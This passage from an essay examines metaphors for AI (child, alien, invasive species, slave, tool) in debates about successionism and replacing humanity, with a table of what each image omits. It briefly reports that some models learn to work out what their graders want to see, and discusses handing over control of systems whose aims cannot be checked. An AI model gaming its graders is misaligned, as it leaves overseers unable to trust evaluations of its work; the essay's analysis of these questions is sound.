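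If his account is right, AI builders would find the comparison attractive whether or not it was sound, so its popularity among them is very little evidence of whether it is sound. The same goes for the popularity of beliefs about doom among safety researchers, so both views have to be judged on their arguments.

Kulveit replied to another critic that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he has in mind, and that those who examine the reasons for it find clear mistakes. That would be a better objection than discomfort, because it addresses the reasons themselves. But it doesn't cover every version, since the philosopher Shiller makes a case for replacing humanity that doesn't depend on calling AI our child.

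### Other images of AI

Critics of the child comparison have images of their own, which also emphasise some facts and omit others. Each is convenient for somebody.

| Image | What it brings to mind | What it leaves out | Who might find it convenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Pride, continuity, a duty to let go | Victims, consent, company ownership | People who build AI |
| Alien | A strange rival with its own aims | Training on human text | People who want to stop AI |
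| Invasive species | Displacement without malice | The people who choose to build and release it | People who want to stop AI |
| Slave | A person whom someone is wronging | Doubt about whether AI has interests | People who want fewer controls on AI |
| Tool | A user who is in charge | Aims that nobody intended | Companies that sell AI |

Hanson is right that "alien" suggests a false history, because AI learned language from human writing and an alien invader would not have. Yet Kelly, who recommends training AIs as we train children, also expects them to be artificial aliens. These views are compatible because he uses "alien" to describe how AIs might think and "child" to describe how he wants us to treat them. Torres's comparison of AI to an invasive species leaves out human choice, since rats reach an island by accident, while companies release AI on purpose and could decide not to.

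"Slave" is the most accusatory of these words, and like "child" it can lead people to assume an answer to a question they haven't considered, in this case whether AI has interests at all. Some people instead call robots "clankers", a half-joking slur that treats AI as an outsider. One of Kulveit's readers pointed out that this is odd, because nobody needs to exclude something that has no moral standing.

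"Tool" was among the most common metaphors for AI in Cheng and colleagues' survey, and they suggest that it may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". It suits a program that sorts photographs, but some models have learned to work out what their graders want to see, which ordinary tools can't do. Someone who thinks of such a model as a tool may check only whether it does the job, and may also be slow to notice if a later system can suffer.

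Replacing an image with the facts it stands for shows how much the image contributes to an argument. "We should let our children go" becomes "we should give up control of systems that a few companies trained, that may become more capable than we are, and whose aims we can't yet check". "We should repel the aliens" becomes "we should stop those companies from building systems that learned from us but may not care about us". A reader could agree with either longer version, but would probably want reasons first.
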